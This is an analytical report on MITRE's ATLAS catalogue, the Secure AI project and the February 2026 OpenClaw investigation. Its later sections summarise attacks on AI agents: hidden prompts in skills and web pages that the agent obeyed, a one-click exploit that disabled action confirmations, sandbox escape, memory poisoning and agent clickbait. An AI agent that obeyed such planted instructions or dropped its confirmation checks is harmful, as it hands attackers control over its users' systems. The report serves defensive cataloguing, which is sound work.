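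The Center already had a tool for this kind of upkeep, ATT&CK Sync, which helps organizations bring ATT&CK's changes into their own systems. The tool sets the old and new values of each changed entry side by side. In the Center's comparison of versions 18 and 19, for example, one entry on scheduled jobs has a new web address. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a change like that and concentrate on the ones that alter an entry's meaning. MITRE keeps a copy of the tool in ATLAS's GitHub account, so the ATLAS team had access to it, but the copy doesn't show how often the team has used it.

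Colter and colleagues promised that when ATT&CK released a new version, ATLAS would "update in kind". Liaghati and Baker more cautiously described a plan that "may" keep the two in sync. MITRE released the next version, ATT&CK v16, within a month, on October 31, 2024. The next update in MITRE's ATLAS release history is from March 2025, so the website had no matching release for more than four months.

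On April 28, 2026, MITRE released ATT&CK v19, which split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July version of ATLAS, still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, last changed in April 2025. The team revised many techniques in the file on May 27, a month after v19 came out, so it could have changed the tactic then.

MITRE may have had a good reason to leave the tactic alone. ATLAS defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, which seems much closer to Stealth than to Defense Impairment, so splitting the tactic might have left ATLAS with a nearly empty column. Renaming it, however, would have kept the two catalogs consistent. The promise could also have meant only that MITRE would refresh the combined STIX data, which is separate from the July file. But if it meant that the ATLAS matrix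 would follow ATT&CK's structure, MITRE had not kept it by July 2026.

MITRE released ATT&CK v20 on October 13, 2026, so the July file cannot show whether ATLAS followed that version. Matching v20 would take more than renaming a tactic, because MITRE added techniques that focus on AI or that attackers carry out with AI's help, along with a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. ATT&CK now overlaps with ATLAS, and MITRE has to decide which attacks belong in both catalogs and how to link the entries.

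## The second Secure AI project and the OpenClaw investigation, 2025–2026

The Center announced its second Secure AI project in May 2025 and ended it with the April 2026 updates to ATLAS. In its Impact Report for 2025, MITRE called this the Center's largest project ever, with 17 members, including all ten Research Partners. Cunningham and Dotter thanked only 16 members. The other is almost certainly Bank of America, the only Research Partner on the Advisory Council missing from their list. Ten of the 16 had also taken part in the first project. The other six were Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Siemens and Sopra Steria.

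### Four aims and their results

The table sets the aims that Sundar announced beside the results that Cunningham and Dotter reported a year later.

| Aim, May 2025 | Result, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expand ATLAS, covering both attacks on AI and attackers' own use of AI | 45+ techniques and sub-techniques, 10+ mitigations and 20+ case studies; no separate result on attackers' use of AI |
| Speed up the sharing of AI incidents | None reported |
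| Build a common platform for finding vulnerabilities in AI | None reported |
| Write playbooks for imitating attacks on AI | Guidance, playbook structures and first scenarios, with the code still to be released |

Incident sharing continued, but there is little evidence of how well it worked. MITRE still asks for incident data on the Secure AI project page, as it did in the Impact Report, but neither the page nor the report gives the number of incidents received.

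Sundar had planned for the vulnerability platform to connect existing tools that scan and attack models, so that anyone who received a vulnerability report could reproduce the flaw. The planned partners were the AI Risk Database and the AI working groups of CVE and CWE, MITRE's list of common types of software weakness. In the 2026 roadmap, Sundar mentioned "vulnerability analysis" as one of several kinds of tool to develop, but not the shared platform or these partners. The Center has not announced a finished platform, and may have made its aim part of that broader plan.

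The team made more progress on the playbooks. The first scenarios imitate prompt injection against a company's chatbot. The team wrote them for Ansible, a program that carries out tasks listed in a text file. Users can choose which model to attack, so a bank could run the same test on its current model and on the one it plans to buy. The team planned to publish the code on GitHub and turn it into plugins for CALDERA, which has had an ATLAS plugin since 2023.

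Cunningham and Dotter also reported improvements beyond the four aims, including monthly releases and the ATLAS Knowledge Graph. The graph lets users search ATLAS through the connections between its entries. For example, a user could start with a case study, find its techniques and then look up the mitigations for each one.

### Technique maturity

Another addition was a filter that sorts techniques by the evidence behind them. The labels it uses came first, in the September 2025 data. MITRE defined three levels of technique maturity:

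- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic AI system.
- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

ATT&CK does not need the two lower levels because MITRE's *Contribute*, the guidance for people who propose ATT&CK entries, excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory experiments and methods that only red teams have used. The Morris II email worm would not have qualified for ATT&CK. ATLAS has accepted such work from the start.

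Including techniques known only from research gives defenders earlier warning, but it also places experiments alongside real attacks in the same matrix. The labels let security teams tell them apart. A company with a small budget could start with the realized techniques that apply to its systems and periodically check whether any others have moved to a higher label.

The labels don't measure how common an attack is, because one real incident is enough to make a technique "realized". That incident may also have involved a very different product from the one a company uses. The label also depends on how carefully someone has read the evidence. For example, counting ShadowRay's unconfirmed replacement of models as a real attack would give that technique a higher label than the evidence supports.

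### How much of the growth belongs to the Center

The best baseline for ATLAS's growth is version 5.0.0, which MITRE released in September 2025, about four months into the project. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, gives the November figures from MITRE's change log. The May 2026 count comes from MITRE's data file (2026), and the August figures come from EC-Council, a training and certification company that cites the ATLAS website.

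| Release or date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 101 | – | – | – |
| August 2026 | 170 (probably both kinds) | – | 35 | 57 |

EC-Council calls all 170 entries techniques, but the number probably includes sub-techniques. Otherwise ATLAS would have gained 69 techniques in three months, after gaining 17 in the previous six.

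Between September and May, ATLAS gained 35 techniques, and at least ten sub-techniques if the number of sub-techniques did not fall after November. That makes at least 45 new entries in eight months, and 58 by August. ATLAS had added the previous 65 over more than four years, starting with its launch in 2021. The pace therefore rose about fourfold during the project, but the Center can't take credit for all of the increase, because AI agents were also spreading quickly and gave researchers many new attacks to describe.

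Zenity, another contributor, lists five techniques in the first ATLAS release of 2026, in addition to the 15 entries from September. One is AI Agent Clickbait, in which a web page tricks a browsing agent into clicking a button or copying malicious code. Zenity also contributed to a case study on SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through an OpenAI service for building assistants, which made its traffic look like ordinary AI use.

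The totals give some indication of whether the Center's "45+" includes Zenity's 20 entries. If the Center counted from May 2025, its count covers the September entries, and ATLAS gained at least 60 techniques and sub-techniques by late May 2026. "45+" would be an oddly low figure for that gain. Without Zenity's entries, the total would be between 40 and 53, which fits much better. If the Center started counting after the September release, the 15 entries from that release are excluded anyway, and only the five from 2026 are in doubt.

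The number of mitigations suggests the earlier start. ATLAS gained only nine between September 2025 and August 2026, while the Center counts at least ten. But the difference is small, and MITRE may have merged or withdrawn some entries. On either reading, the Center's total probably leaves out Zenity's September work.

This still doesn't show that the Center's members wrote 45 entries. Cunningham and Dotter said that Secure AI "helped develop, update, and expand" the matrix, which could cover anything from discovering an attack to commenting on a draft. The same caution applies to the case studies. ATLAS gained 24 between September and August, so the Center's "20+" must include nearly all of them or some from before September. Secure AI probably contributed to most of the recent growth, but the public figures don't show how much it contributed.

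### Four OpenClaw cases

The OpenClaw investigation is the clearest example of the Center and the ATLAS team working together. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act on a user's systems without constant supervision. Users can add "skills", packages that give the agent new abilities, from a public registry called ClawdHub. On February 9, 2026, MITRE published a short report on four cases that security researchers had revealed in the previous 15 days.

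| Date | What researchers found or demonstrated | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| January 25 | Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet | Credentials for connected services, and full control inside the agent's container |
| January 26 | A skill on ClawdHub could carry a hidden malicious prompt | The ability to run code on the user's computer |
| February 1 | A single click on a malicious link could compromise the agent | Control of the computer itself, outside the agent's protected environment |
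| February 3 | A web page could contain instructions that the agent obeyed | Lasting remote control of the agent |

All four cases are the work of researchers. The open control panels were a real danger to their owners, but MITRE did not report that criminals had used them. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) called the cases "incidents", which could mislead readers.

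MITRE wrote in the report that the malicious skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. In the same sentence, it described how researchers exploited flaws in an interface to create a false sense of trust in the skill. The download count may therefore show how easily someone could make a skill look popular rather than how many people installed it.

### What the combined graph added

MITRE matched the steps of each case to ATLAS techniques and drew all the attack paths in one graph, where the paths meet at the techniques they share. Sundar called these meeting points chokepoints because a defense there can interrupt more than one attack. The recurring techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's own tools, and changes to the agent's configuration.

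The case summaries show why this is useful. Three of the attacks involved prompts: the researcher typed instructions into an open control panel, and the skill and the web page each contained a hidden prompt. A good defense against malicious prompts might have weakened all three. The summary of the one-click attack does not include prompt injection. That attack changed the agent's settings so that users no longer had to confirm actions, and it would need a different defense.

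MITRE had little to offer yet for that problem. Its table of techniques and mitigations lists the defense against Modify AI Agent Configuration as "Still Under Investigation", even though this was one of the recurring techniques. The table has the same entry for malicious links and for Escape to Host, in which an attacker breaks out of the agent's protected environment.

Four cases are also too few to establish which techniques attackers are most likely to use. Researchers choose new and interesting targets, and they published all four cases within ten days. MITRE acknowledged that it used maturity as a proxy for likelihood. The graph is a reasonable guide to OpenClaw's weak points, but it can't be used to predict how often criminals will attack them.

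### The Center's part, and the Attack Flow question

Sundar thanked the Center's staff without describing what they did. The investigation report names no individual contributors and mentions the Center only in an invitation to join. The Center's staff clearly took part, but nobody outside MITRE can tell whether they chose the cases, matched the techniques or drew the graph.

Sundar also wrote that the team had been "visualizing the attack flow". This probably did not refer to Attack Flow, the Center's tool for diagramming attacks, because the tool did not yet support ATLAS. Three days later, in the roadmap, Sundar listed that support as work for the coming year. The Center released it on July 30, in version 4, according to Cunningham and Robbins (2026), in *Attack Flow*. The team could have used an unreleased version or entered the ATLAS techniques by hand, but there is no evidence that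 it did either.

An analyst could now draw the OpenClaw cases in Attack Flow with both ATLAS and ATT&CK techniques. The tool can also draft a flow from a written report, which the analyst then checks. Cunningham and Robbins describe two features that suggest missing techniques and mitigations, but both draw on ATT&CK, so their suggestions are less complete for AI.

### Seven techniques "unique to OpenClaw"

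MITRE wrote that it had discovered "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw", but in the next sentence it described all the techniques as already "demonstrated or realized elsewhere in the wild". The two statements can't both be literally true, because a technique that has worked elsewhere is not unique to OpenClaw.

The report doesn't mark which seven it means. Its table has 14 technique entries, counting the variants of prompt injection as one and those of context poisoning as another. Most of them were not new:

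- Five match entries in the September 2025 release, including Modify AI Agent Configuration and AI Agent Context Poisoning.
- Two, AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, are among the five that Zenity lists in the first release of 2026.
- Prompt injection was already in ATLAS, and the ShadowRay case had probably used the supply-chain technique for models.

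That leaves five at most, and the other new techniques may be missing from the table. Vectra AI reports that the February release added Escape to Host, which is in the table, and Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, which is not. ATT&CK has had entries called Escape to Host and Drive-by Compromise for years, so those two names are not new.

MITRE probably meant that the techniques were new to ATLAS, or that the weaknesses were particular to OpenClaw. The table's "Unique OpenClaw Vulnerabilities" column includes some quite specific ones. For example, OpenClaw stored web pages, users' commands and the output of skills in the same memory without recording which to trust. Attackers can exploit this flaw in OpenClaw's design by planting false information in the agent's memory, a technique that also works on other agents.

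The maturity labels in the table can mislead in a similar way, because a reader could easily take "realized" to mean that criminals had already used the technique against OpenClaw. MITRE rated 11 of the 14 entries as demonstrated and three as realized: two supply-chain techniques and the theft of data through an agent's tools. None of the four cases was a criminal attack, so the evidence for "realized" must come from incidents involving other systems.

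In February, MITRE rated prompt injection only as "demonstrated". ATT&CK v20, released in October, added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to 三村 (2026) in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, an article on a Japanese security news site. If MITRE followed its own rule for ATT&CK, it had evidence by then that real attackers had used both.

### Rapid reports and Secure AI 2026

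Cunningham and Dotter credited Secure AI with helping to produce "the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report" but did not give its title. They almost certainly meant the OpenClaw report, because MITRE described its work on OpenClaw as "rapid investigations" and the report as the first in a series, and the Center announced no other candidate before May. The report came out six days after the last of its four cases. By comparison, about six months passed between Oligo's announcement of ShadowRay and the release of the first project's results, which included it.

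The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has not announced a second rapid report. Its *Blog Posts* page, as of December 4, 2026, lists none after OpenClaw and no Secure AI results after May. The posts since then concern Attack Flow and defenses based on ATT&CK. MITRE could have published a later investigation through ATLAS alone, but for now OpenClaw is the only known example of the faster method.

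MITRE was still planning the ATLAS AI Agent in May but now has a public version on GitHub. The agent uses the Knowledge Graph to answer questions about ATLAS.

The 2026 project took over the unfinished work on imitating attacks, along with the wider plans in Sundar's roadmap. In July, AttackIQ hosted a webinar about the latest Secure AI release with speakers from Fujitsu, Ensign InfoSecurity and Fortinet, according to Infosec Conferences' *Advancing MITRE ATLAS Through Collaborative R&D*. The webinar covered the project that had just ended and how members were using ATLAS in their own security work. By early December, the Center had published neither results from the 2026 project nor a list of the members paying for it.
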